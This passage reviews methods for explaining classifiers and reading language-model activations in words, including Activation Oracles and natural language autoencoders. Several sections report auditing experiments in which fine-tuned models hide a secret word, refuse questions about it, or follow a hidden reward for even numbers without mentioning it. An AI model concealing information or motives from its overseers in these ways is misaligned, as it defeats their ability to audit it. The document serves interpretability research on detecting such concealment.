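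The paper proves this lemma only for an idealised linear head with two inputs, and it can fail even in that case. Suppose one label's score is the sum of the two inputs and the other's is always zero. If the explainer adds 1 to the first input and subtracts 1 from the second, this doesn't change the sum, either before or after any swap. The two heads then always agree, even though the explainer has changed h. This does little harm because the outputs still match.

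A more serious problem is that the theorem concerns the logits, while the user sees only the words that GPT-2 chose. Suppose GPT-2 always writes the highest-scoring word. If "eye" scores 5.0, it writes "eye" whether "water" scores 3.0 or 4.9. But the second head receives these scores and can learn that a higher score for "water" means there is water behind the bird. The logits can therefore carry all the information in h without changing the sentence.

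Suppose the classifier relies only on the water. GPT-2 could write "it has a red eye", as a person would, while its logits carry information about both the eye and the water. The second head, as an exact copy of the classifier's head, would use only the water and respond correctly to every swap. This explainer would satisfy the theorem and have a low loss, but its explanation would be false.

The extra losses might still make the text more faithful in practice, because they change GPT-2's logits and so can change its words. But the losses don't require those words to name what the classifier used, so only experiments can show whether they do.

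### Testing explanations with shifted activations

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues created a score called CCMR (Counterfactual Consistency via Multimodal Representation). For each test example, they find the most similar example that the classifier labels differently. They then search for a shift to the test example's h that makes the classifier output this other label, and give the shifted h to the explainer. CCMR measures how well the explainer's labels match the classifier's new ones, using an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. In the paper's text, the explainer's label comes from GPT-2, but in its pseudocode, the label comes from the second head.

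An unusual h can cause GPT-2 to write text that names no label. CCMR leaves out these cases, so the researchers also report a composite score, the harmonic mean of CCMR and the percentage of outputs that name a label. The table gives results for two classifiers on Hateful Memes, where the task is to decide whether a meme is offensive. One uses features from CLIP, and the other is built on FLAVA, another vision-language model.

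| Classifier | Explainer's training | Outputs that name a label | CCMR among those | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Written explanations only | 10.20% | 83.00 | 18.16 |
| CLIP | Also matching predictions | 5.71% | 67.86 | 10.53 |
| CLIP | Full CAuSE | 50.10% | 55.40 | 52.65 |
| FLAVA | Written explanations only | 2.37% | 36.36 | 4.45 |
| FLAVA | Also matching predictions | 64.00% | 34.97 | 45.23 |
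| FLAVA | Full CAuSE | 16.76% | 49.68 | 25.06 |

With CLIP, the composite score rose from 18.16 to 52.65 because about five times as many outputs named a label, though the full system still named no label about half the time. Among the outputs that did name one, agreement with the classifier fell from 83.00 to 55.40. That is only slightly better than random guessing, which would score about 50 with two equally common labels.

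CAuSE had the highest composite score for 10 of the 12 combinations of classifier and dataset. The exceptions were FLAVA on Hateful Memes and VisualBERT on e-SNLI-VE, where CAuSE scored 63.83 and the version that only matched predictions scored 68.89. Some of its wins were narrow, such as 66.02 against 65.56 for Qwen-VL on Hateful Memes. The researchers used the same random seed throughout, so the results don't show how much scores vary between training runs.

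CCMR tests only whether the explainer gives the right label. An explanation that begins "offensive because" passes for an offensive meme whatever reason follows.

Agreement on ordinary inputs is even weaker evidence of faithfulness, because two models that usually answer correctly will usually agree. On VQA-X, the vision-language model LLaVA scored 88.12 for agreement with the classifier when it was only prompted, without access to any activations. CAuSE's four classifiers scored between 61.15 and 87.83.

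One comparison came closer to testing the reasons given in the explanations. A multimodal language model ranked explanations from three versions of the explainer by how well they fitted VisualBERT's prediction and the words and image regions that LIME had identified as influential. On a scale where three equally good explanations would score 1 each, CAuSE averaged between 1.01 and 1.15 on the three datasets, and the version trained only on written explanations averaged between 0.87 and 0.98. The advantage is small and depends on the reliability of both LIME and the model that ranked the explanations.

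### The black-and-white storm

The extra losses made explanations less like human ones, especially on VQA-X. BLEU-4 scores, which range from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.12 with CLIP, from 0.41 to 0.19 with VisualBERT and from 0.45 to 0.07 with FLAVA. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility, because a classifier's reasons may differ from a person's.

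In their main example, the Qwen-VL classifier answered "yes" to the question "Is a storm going on?" about a photograph. The explainer trained only on human sentences wrote "the answer is in the sky above the clouds", while CAuSE wrote "yes because it is black and white". The researchers suggest that CAuSE's explanation reveals that the classifier used the lack of colour as a shortcut instead of recognising storm clouds.

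This would be a valuable discovery, but the paper doesn't test it. One could remove the colour from a photograph of a sunny day and check whether the classifier's answer changes to "yes". Without such a test, the sentence could equally be a poor explanation that happens to mention something visible in the picture.

BLEU-4 may also have dropped because GPT-2's writing got worse. In another example, CAuSE generated "This answer bathroom is a bathroom because A toilet sits along the back wall." Two annotators rated the fluency of its VQA-X explanations at 2.55 out of 5, compared with 3.05 for the version trained only on human sentences. They rated CAuSE's explanations higher on how well they justified the prediction, at 2.53 compared with 1.90. But the annotators saw only the inputs and predictions, so they couldn't tell which justifications described the classifier.

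### Rebuilding an X-ray from its explanation

Earlier systems for MIMIC-NLE, the chest X-ray dataset, learned from explanations paired with particular images. Kayser and colleagues gave a language model the image features, the full set of predictions and the diagnosis to explain. Hamza and colleagues later added related medical facts from a knowledge graph to LLaVA's input. *WeNLEX* reports that this gave the best results on the dataset.

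WeNLEX replaces the paired explanations with five sentences chosen at random from radiologists' reports for each of seven diagnoses. For each diagnosis the classifier predicts, an adapted language encoder receives the image features, the predictions and the name of the diagnosis. It produces a list of 768 numbers that represents a sentence, and a separate decoder can turn this list into words.

Because the radiologists' sentences aren't paired with the training X-rays, WeNLEX compares the two groups of sentences as a whole. Let x stand for the generated lists and y for the radiologists'. The difference between the groups, called maximum mean discrepancy, is

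MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 mean k(x, y)

where k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for very different ones. Suppose each list has only one number, σ is 1 and the radiologists' two sentences are at 0 and 2. If the system always generates a sentence at 1, the discrepancy is 1 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.35. If it generates sentences at 0 and 2, the discrepancy is zero. The loss therefore rewards a realistic variety of sentences without specifying which X-ray each belongs to.

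A further network turns the 768 numbers into a greyscale image, which the classifier processes as if it were an X-ray. One loss compares the classifier's activations for this image with its activations for the original X-ray. If the X-ray has several diagnoses, each has its own image, and the system averages the activations from these images before making the comparison. Another loss trains each image to produce the classifier's original prediction for that diagnosis. The target is the classifier's own prediction even when it is wrong, which was not true of the reward in the 2016 bird explainer.

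These losses depend on the classifier more directly than human sentences do, but they still allow false explanations. The network that makes the image learns alongside the sentence generator, so the two can develop a private code. In the grebe example, the image network could learn to produce open water whenever it receives the sentence "it has a red eye". A classifier that relies on water would then make the right prediction from the new image, even though the sentence doesn't mention water.

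The loss for matching the activations rewards sentences for preserving details that the classifier didn't use, because the activations contain information about the whole image. The image also comes from the 768 numbers rather than the decoded words, and the words may leave out some of what those numbers contain.

### A better classifier and mixed evidence of faithfulness

*WeNLEX* compares its system with one trained on a full set of paired explanations. The table gives the classifier's performance as AUC, which measures how well it ranks cases, with 50 being random and 100 perfect. For the deletion test, the vision-language model CheXagent finds the parts of the X-ray that an explanation refers to. The researchers mask those parts and check whether the classifier's decision changes and how much its score for the diagnosis shifts.

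| System | Classifier's AUC | Decisions changed by masking | Change in score | Prediction recovered from the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired explanations, trained jointly | 64.08 | 97.63% | 0.565 | 89.97% |
| WeNLEX, frozen classifier | 65.13 | 91.48% | 0.333 | 90.46% |
| WeNLEX, trained jointly | 67.34 | 95.65% | 0.320 | 91.21% |

Training the classifier together with WeNLEX raised its AUC by 2.21 points, while joint training with paired explanations gave a lower AUC than training the classifier alone. It is unclear whether the sentences caused the improvement, because rebuilding X-rays from an ordinary list of numbers might have helped as much, and the paper doesn't test this.

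The system with paired explanations did better on both deletion measures, so the results don't support a general claim that WeNLEX's explanations are more faithful. They also aren't good evidence that the paired explanations are more faithful, because the two jointly trained systems have different classifiers, and masking may change one classifier's decisions more easily than the other's. The paper also doesn't compare the masked regions with random regions of the same size.

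An early version of WeNLEX gives another reason to doubt the test. It matched the sentences by training two networks against each other instead of using MMD, and it had none of the losses designed for faithfulness. It generated very similar sentences for each diagnosis, yet masking changed 94.72% of decisions, more than for the final system with the same frozen classifier.

The other measures provide little evidence about the classifier's reasons. CheXagent could recover 91% of the jointly trained system's predictions from that system's sentences, but the sentence generator receives the name of the diagnosis as an input and can repeat it. Another score measures whether a sentence mentions the evidence, such as lung opacity, that the classifier predicted as a separate output. WeNLEX scored 10.61 out of 100 and the system with paired explanations scored 10.37. Over three runs with a frozen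 classifier, this score had a standard deviation of 1.16, so the difference is probably noise.

Changing the 35 sentences can adapt WeNLEX's style to a new audience. When GPT-4o rewrote them in plain language, the average reading level fell from about US grade 13 to grade 10. But in one example, "basilar opacity" became "widened areas" and "atelectasis or scarring" became "barely visible". The share of predictions that CheXagent could recover from the sentences fell from 90.46% to 64.35%, while masking still changed 91.43% of decisions.

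The deletion test probably missed this loss of meaning because the plain sentences still named the right part of the lung. Yamauchi and colleagues similarly object that masking a snake tests "snake body" and "scaly texture" at once. An explanation can therefore identify the right region but be wrong about what the classifier used there.

### Starting from influential neurons

Some methods need no human explanations of the task. Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, build a sentence from the neurons that contributed most to a prediction. They tested this on ResNet18, a convolutional network trained on the 1,000 ImageNet categories.

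Their program uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the predicted category's score backwards through the layers, and selects the ten neurons with the largest shares. A tool called MILAN describes each neuron by finding the training images that activate it most and writing a phrase for what they have in common. The program also records where each neuron was active on a three-by-three grid over the photograph. GPT-4 then turns the phrases and positions into an explanation, such as that the model chose "lakeside" because it detected water in the lower half of the image.

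To test the explanations, people read them and covered the parts of the photograph they mentioned, up to half its area. This changed 88% of the classifier's predictions, compared with 60% for explanations from NLX-GPT and 50% for captions from an older system. In another test, people read an explanation and then chose up to five neurons from a list of MILAN's descriptions. Switching off these neurons changed 66% of predictions, compared with about 20% for the other two systems.

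Both tests favour the neuron-based explanations. These are much longer than the alternatives and mention more of the image, so people may have covered a larger area of it. They also contain MILAN's phrases, which makes the corresponding neurons easy to find on the list. The results still show that a reader can use the text to identify neurons that matter, which explanations learned from people usually don't allow.

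The last step can undo some of this. Wojciechowski and colleagues instruct GPT-4 to leave out detected objects that don't fit the category and never to mention the omission. Their prompt gives the example of "animal heads" for a picture labelled "dentist". If a neuron for animal heads had contributed to that prediction, the explanation would leave out something the developer would want to know.

GPT-4 can also reinterpret a neuron to fit the label. In one explanation for "volcano", it wrote that a gusher of water "could be interpreted as lava". Human judges found that 44% of the explanations left out information and 8% added it. They compared each explanation with the list of neurons, so some of the omissions may follow instructions in the prompt.

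### Steering text towards a classifier's features

Sammani and Deligiannis (2025), in *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, search for a sentence that matches the classifier's features. The last layer of an image classifier stores a list of weights w for each category, and the category's score is the dot product f · w, where f is the list of features for the image. The 1,000 category names and their weights therefore give 1,000 examples of translating text into the classifier's feature space. A small network learns this translation in about ten seconds.

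A frozen GPT-2 then writes the explanation. At each word, the system takes 512 possible next words, translates each resulting sentence into the classifier's space and measures its cosine similarity to f. It then adjusts a few extra inputs to GPT-2 to make words with high similarity more likely. After 20 rounds, it has 20 sentences and keeps the one that CLIP scores as the best match for the image.

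In one example, a classifier mistook a leatherback turtle for a volcano, and the explanation cited lava and "a bright red glow". Sammani and Deligiannis conclude that the classifier is sensitive to changes in colour. The red light may well have caused the error, but they don't report testing this by changing the colour. The word "volcano" would also have raised the sentence's similarity to f, because f already matched the classifier's weights for "volcano" well enough to produce that prediction. GPT-2 is likely to mention lava once a sentence is about volcanoes.

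A phrase's similarity to f also doesn't measure its influence on the score. Suppose a photograph of a brambling gives f = (3, 1), where the first number represents seeds and the second represents orange plumage, and the classifier's weights for "brambling" are (0, 1). The phrase "birdseed", with vector (1, 0), has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to f, but seeds have no effect on the brambling score. "Orange plumage", with vector (0, 1), has a similarity of only 0.32, although the whole score comes from the plumage.

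The results reflect this problem. For ResNet-50, the new method's explanations scored 30.56 on CLIP's measure of fit to the image, compared with about 28.5 for NLX-GPT and Uni-NLX, but CLIP had also selected the final sentences. A more relevant test was to generate a picture from each explanation and compare the classifier's features for that picture with its features for the original. On this test, the new method scored 0.708 for ResNet-50, and the best older system scored 0.710. For DINOv2, a transformer, the new method scored 0.314, and the older systems scored between 0.354 and 0.362. The older systems had no access to either classifier.

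Sammani and Deligiannis argue that this last measure is poor because cosine similarity ignores the size of the features. But their own method relies on cosine similarity to guide GPT-2.

### Combining the two approaches

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* presents TEXTER, which finds the six neurons that contributed most to a prediction, generates an image that strongly activates them, and picks the phrases that best fit this image. For a photograph of a cat among cushions, Text-To-Concept chose "cushions", while TEXTER chose "whisker spots".

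The final phrase still depends on similarity, so it can describe something in the generated image that doesn't support the prediction. Yamauchi and colleagues found that, for one transformer, moving the features towards TEXTER's top phrase lowered the predicted category's score for 62.5% of images. The share was smaller for Text-To-Concept.

Their own method, FaithTrace, ranks candidate phrases by how much they raise the score. Its top phrases lowered the score for at most 4.2% of images across five classifiers, partly because the same measure was used to choose and test them. When a classifier mistook a jay for a little blue heron, FaithTrace chose "wetland habitat", and most of the training photographs of little blue herons do show wetlands. A birdwatcher's description would leave out this kind of reliance on the background. But FaithTrace can choose only from about 130 phrases that other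 models generate for each prediction, so it can't report a cause missing from that list.

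## Can a language model learn to answer questions about activations?

Unlike FaithTrace, a language model that reads activations could answer any question in its own words. It would need training examples, but nobody knows the right description of an activation. Researchers know which text produced the activation, so they can ask the model about that text and check its answer. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a model this way in *LatentQA*, and most later systems have used the same kind of training target.

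### One training example

Suppose a researcher tells a language model to talk like a pirate, then gives it a user's question about what to cook. The researcher stores the activations that one layer computes for the user's question. A training example then has three parts:

- **Activations:** the stored numbers for the words "What should I cook tonight?"
- **Question:** "How will the assistant speak?"
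- **Answer:** "Like a pirate."

The model processed the words about cooking after the instruction, so their activations can contain information about that instruction even though the words don't mention pirates. A second copy of the model receives the activations and the question, but not the instruction, and is trained to write the answer using the usual word-by-word loss.

Pan and colleagues compare teaching a language model to answer questions about activations with training a vision-language model on images paired with questions and answers. The activations take the place of the images.

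The method doesn't need people to write explanations, because a language model can generate the conversations, questions and answers. But the training answers still depend only on the text. If one model follows the pirate instruction and another stores it but ignores it, the training answer is the same for both. The human-written sentences for the two grebe classifiers had the same problem.

### How an Activation Oracle works

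*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) trained readers on a wider range of questions and tested them on tasks unlike those they were trained on. An Activation Oracle is a copy of the model under study with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that are trained while the original weights stay fixed. Its prompt contains the layer number, then a placeholder for each stored activation, then a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

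The oracle processes this prompt as ordinary text through its first two layers. By then it has computed an activation r of its own at each placeholder. The system rescales the stored activation v to the length of r and adds it:

r′ = r + ‖r‖ v / ‖v‖

For example, if r = (3, 4) and v = (0, 2), then r has length 5 and v has direction (0, 1), so r′ = (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). A stored activation of (0, 20) would give the same result, so the oracle receives the direction of an activation but not its size. LatentQA instead replaced r with v. When Karvonen and colleagues tried that after the second layer, the numbers at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training.

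They trained each oracle on about a million examples:

| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about instructions, from LatentQA | 64,000 | A short answer, such as the assistant's tone |
| Classification, from seven datasets | 336,000 | "Yes" or "no" |
| Surrounding text | 600,000 | The words just before or after the stored activations |

The surrounding-text task needs no written questions, so any collection of text can supply examples. Training Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, took only about ten hours on one GPU.

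### What the oracles recovered

Karvonen and colleagues first tested the oracles on seven classification datasets left out of training, with questions such as whether a headline is about China. The oracle received one activation from near the end of each text. The oracles did clearly better than untrained copies of the models, which performed close to chance.

The harder tests used questions about information that never appeared in the text. One test used models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. In another, the model followed a hidden instruction that it had to decode. A third used models fine-tuned on facts about 100 invented people, and the prompt contained only a person's name.

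| Test | Activation Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 21% | 4% for the best earlier method that uses activations |
| Hidden instruction | 59% | 52% for the best earlier method that uses activations |
| Invented people, open-weight models | About 14% | About 5% for untrained copies |

On the third test, an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. None of the oracles had received activations from a fine-tuned model during training, so they had learned something more general than how to answer their training questions. The scores are still low for a tool someone might use to inspect a model. Prompting methods that need no activations also beat the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tests.

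Variety in the training data helped. Training on all three tasks gave the best score in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. When Karvonen and colleagues held the total at 400,000 examples, replacing some of the questions with surrounding text still improved most results.

### Reading the activation or reconstructing the text

An oracle can answer a question about a text by reconstructing the text from the activations and then answering as any reader would. Researchers call this text inversion. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that different prompts almost surely produce different activations, so the activations usually contain the information needed to do this. An oracle that works this way tells us nothing about the model beyond what a person could learn from the prompt.

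*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examined whether such readers provide information beyond the input text, and introduced the test with invented people. In their version, Karvonen and colleagues shuffled the facts so that a person's name gave no clue to them. "Ahmed Hassan" might come from Italy and like jollof rice. An oracle that recovered the name and guessed from general knowledge would probably answer that he comes from Egypt. To answer correctly, it has to find what the fine-tuned model learned about him.

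In the 2025 study, LatentQA readers scored only slightly above chance, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The better results for Activation Oracles suggest that wider training helps, but the two studies used different versions of the data. The activations may also contain little of the relevant information. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions. On a related dataset, even linear probes, simple classifiers trained on activations to detect one property, reached only 25%.

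The model reading the activations may also answer from its own knowledge. In one of the oracles' training tasks, which uses SNLI, the activations come from the premise and the question contains the hypothesis. An oracle can therefore guess the answer from the hypothesis without using the activations, as earlier models that read only the hypothesis did.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trained a reader to answer questions about activations, then asked it the same questions with the activations removed. The reader kept much of its improvement on classification but did far worse at recovering facts and summarising the text. A high classification score is therefore weak evidence that a reader uses the activations. A correct name or date is stronger evidence because it is much harder to guess.

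### One reader for several models

The Universal Activation Verbalizer was designed to let one language model, the reader, interpret the activations of others. Activations from two models may be lists of numbers with different lengths and may store the same information differently, so each combination of model and layer needs its own adapter. This small network turns one activation into several lists with the same form as the reader's word representations. The reader receives these lists before the question.

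Training starts with text inversion, in which the adapter learns to supply representations from which the frozen reader can reproduce the original text. The adapter and some extra weights in the reader then train together on about 950,000 questions and answers. To add another model, researchers can keep the trained reader and train only a new adapter.

The table gives BERTScore, which uses a language model's representations to compare the meaning of an answer with the meaning of the correct answer. Higher scores are better.

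| Model under study | Reader | Facts | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Universal Activation Verbalizer, same model | 0.374 | 0.344 |
| Qwen3-4B | Same, reader first trained for Llama | 0.372 | 0.347 |
| Qwen3-4B | LatentQA | 0.349 | 0.327 |
| Qwen3-4B | Activation Oracle | 0.158 | 0.234 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Universal Activation Verbalizer, same model | 0.421 | 0.379 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Universal Activation Verbalizer, Qwen3-4B as reader | 0.402 | 0.369 |
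| Llama-3.1-8B | LatentQA | 0.408 | 0.370 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Activation Oracle | 0.397 | 0.362 |

The main gain is flexibility. A reader half the size of the Llama model did almost as well as Llama reading its own activations, and reusing a reader caused no measurable drop in performance for Qwen. The improvement over LatentQA is small for both models. LatentQA's results may also depend on the implementation, since *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the method from the released code and weights.

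All the questions in this comparison are about the input text, so text inversion counts as success. The study therefore describes its answers as a readout of what an activation contains, not an explanation of what the model did. In their interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge similar care with probes, because finding information in a network does not settle what one can conclude from it.

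### Questions that the text can't easily answer

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) changed the training questions to make text inversion less useful. The questions were built from reasoning written by the model under study. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split each piece in two and wrote a question about the second part. The oracle received activations only from the first part. A good question was hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations, for example because the model was already preparing its next step.

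They measured the effect using AObench, a set of tests they created, with scores adjusted for guessing. Replacing LatentQA's questions raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. Using the model's own reasoning instead of web pages for the surrounding-text task raised it from 0.244 to 0.274. They also gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers at once and doubled the strength at which the system adds them. All four changes together raised the score to 0.435.

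The new oracles also gave more specific answers and invented fewer details. The score on the tests for invented details, where higher is better, rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. Bauer and colleagues nonetheless call the gains in capability marginal.

One of their tests addresses text inversion. It gives the oracle activations from identical words that followed different earlier text, and checks whether the answers differ in a meaningful way. The new oracles improved substantially on this test. However, an oracle could do well by recovering the earlier text from the activations, so the test shows that it uses more than the words at those positions. It doesn't show that the oracle reports the model's reasoning.

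A stronger control is to train another copy of the model on the same questions, giving it all the text up to that point but no activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this once, early in the project, and the copy performed about as well as the oracle, though they don't treat the result as strong evidence. If further tests confirmed it, oracles could still help find where a model stores information or inspect a fine-tuned model, but they would add little to reading what a model has written.

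Predictive Concept Decoders (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) restrict what the reader receives. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), they pass each activation through a learned set of concepts, only a few of which can be active at once. If the active concepts for the cooking question were "food" and "pirate speech", the reader would have to base its answer on those two, and a researcher could check which one it needed. This makes answers easier to trace to the activation, although a reader could still add a wrong detail to a correct concept.

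### Concepts that an oracle learns to leave out

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle read a fine-tuned model worse after training on that model's activations. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained an oracle on each copy's activations. They then asked each oracle for the hidden word in various copies. The table shows the clearest results, which come from copies that gave hints and were fine-tuned only on the word game.

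| Oracle's training | Exact word | Exact or closely related word |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| Copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The "leaf" oracle often failed to report "leaf", though it could still report "moon". This is probably because every activation in its training data carried some trace of "leaf", while the answers to the training questions were unrelated to leaves, so the oracle could lower its loss by learning to ignore that trace.

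A linear probe could still detect the word inside the oracle, so the oracle received the information but failed to put it into words. When an oracle doesn't mention a concept, that is therefore poor evidence that the concept is absent. Training on the original model avoids most of the problem. Probes offer a second check, but they can find only concepts the researcher already thought to look for.

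Every oracle did worse on copies trained to refuse questions about their secret, and the differences between oracles were smaller. The 94% is also much higher than the 21% Karvonen and colleagues reported. This is probably partly because 90% of the fine-tuning data for their secret-word models was ordinary conversation, which weakens the traces of the word.

### Knowing when an answer is right

Oracles give wrong answers in the same confident tone as right ones. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) looked for a measure of confidence that users could rely on. Confidence scores are calibrated if answers scored at 80%, for example, are correct 80% of the time. They tested four oracles on the secret-word task, with 20 possible words and 6,000 questions for each combination of method and oracle. The oracles were right between 17%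 and 65% of the time.

Asking an oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. One oracle gave a rating of 100 both when it correctly named the secret word "blue" and when it gave a wrong answer. Its average rating was higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

A better method asks the same question 20 times, with some randomness, and takes the share of the most common answer:

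confidence = (number of samples with the most common answer) / 20

If "blue" comes up 15 times in 20 answers, the confidence is 75%. In the example above, this method gave 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the wrong one. It was the best calibrated of the methods for free-text answers. Five secret words with known answers were enough to choose how much randomness to use. With more labelled examples, rescaling the probability the oracle assigns to its answer worked about as well and needed only one answer instead of 20.

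The best results came from scoring each of the 20 possible words directly. For some oracles this more than doubled accuracy, because it ruled out generic answers such as "secret". But an auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding has no such list, and this method always picks a word from the list even if none is right.

Bauer and colleagues filtered answers by whether repeated samples agreed. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the questions still had an answer.

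Some apparent failures come from how researchers score the answers. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen tend to say "no" whatever the question. When they asked whether a model was flattering its user, accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. But the oracle usually gave "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct, and ranking the cases by that probability gave an AUC of 0.83.

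### Rebuilding the activation from its description

Known answers limit training to facts that researchers can obtain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic replaced them with a test that works for any activation, which is whether another model can rebuild the activation from its description alone. Their system, a natural language autoencoder, has two parts. The verbaliser reads an activation h and writes a description z. The reconstructor reads z and produces an activation ĥ. Training lowers the squared difference between them:

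L = average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

The system first rescales every activation to length 1. If h = (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6), the error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare the average error with the average error from always guessing the average activation. If the two averages were 0.08 and 0.4, the system would explain 1 − 0.08/0.4 = 80% of the variance.

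The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, like the 2016 bird explainer. In the versions for open-weight models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation. Training compares these with each other, as in R1-Zero, and favours those with the smallest reconstruction error.

This process couldn't start from two plain copies of a language model, because the verbaliser wrote nonsense. So the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise passages of text. The verbaliser learned to write each summary from the activation at the end of the passage, and the reconstructor learned to produce that activation from the summary. After this warm start, the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and training on reconstruction raised the figure to 60–80%.

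The method is therefore only partly unsupervised. The summaries are another target based on known text, and Claude wrote them without access to the activations. They also have a lasting effect, because a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its initial way of writing. The finished descriptions still have the short paragraphs and bold headings of Claude's summaries.

The two parts could have developed a private code, as the sentence generator and image network in WeNLEX could. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points or translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

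The researchers also tested whether a description captures something that affects the model's behaviour. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the descriptions of its activations. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. This is better evidence than agreement with the text, because it links the description's wording to the model's output. Other systems train explainers on the results of such interventions.

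### Invented claims

The descriptions also contain many false statements. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

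Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results for individual claims were too noisy to show which ones to trust.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open-weight models. An index combining the share of unsupported claims and the number of writing defects rose as reconstruction improved during training, with correlations of 0.78, 0.90 and 0.96 for the three models. In explanations from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released, 76% to 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source text.

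Yet these descriptions were informative. From the description alone, another language model could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A false detail can help with reconstruction if it resembles the truth, and the reward doesn't distinguish such a hint from a true statement. For example, one passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description included invented names such as "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". These may help the reconstructor infer that the passage has just revealed someone's full name and roughly how it is spelt.

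Lek and colleagues also cite Zhang and Turner (2026), who found that autoencoders with different warm starts reconstructed activations about equally well but produced explanations that differed in plausibility. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an explanation is correct.

A true statement can also earn nothing. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the description correctly says that it is horizontal. Two possibilities remain, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and their average is (0, 0). With activations of length 1, the lowest possible average error is

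2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the remaining possibilities. The error is 2 with the description and 2 without it, so training doesn't reward the verbaliser for ruling out half of the options.

Lek and colleagues propose an alternative, Flow-NLA, which gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description. If the noisy copy lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the reconstructor can now use the word "horizontal" to tell which is right, and the verbaliser earns a reward for including it. On all three models, the descriptions stayed about as useful, while unsupported claims and writing defects grew less than with the original training. But the reward still depends on predicting the activation, so training can still reinforce a false hint.

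Rewarding only claims that the source text supports would penalise inventions more directly, but it would also penalise some valuable findings. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions of its activations suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker before anything in the message pointed that way. Such a reward would have penalised this claim because the text didn't support it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed it up and found faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

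## Can explanations be trained on measured facts about a model?

People would write the same explanation for both grebe classifiers when the bird is on a lake, but a researcher can tell the classifiers apart by setting the water value to 0. Classifier A, which uses only the eye, still outputs "western grebe", while classifier B changes its answer. The sentence "the answer would change without the water" is therefore a correct training target for B and a wrong one for A.

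Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first released in November 2025, trained explainers on results of this kind. They ran an experiment T on a task model M, put the result into words and trained an explainer to predict those words when given a question q about the experiment:

L = − average over q of log p(T(M, q) | q)

The training uses the usual word-by-word loss, but the target is a measured result instead of a human-written sentence. Activation Oracles, by contrast, learned mostly from answers that depend on the text a model has read, regardless of what the model did with it. Training on measured results leaves the task model frozen, so a model that "explains itself" is a fine-tuned copy explaining the original.

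### What activates a feature?

One kind of question is about which inputs activate a direction v, a list of numbers as long as the activation h. The dot product h · v measures how strongly a word activates the direction, where h is the activation at that word. Li and colleagues took their directions from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features out of about 131,000 per layer. One feature might be active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", so "city names" would describe it well.

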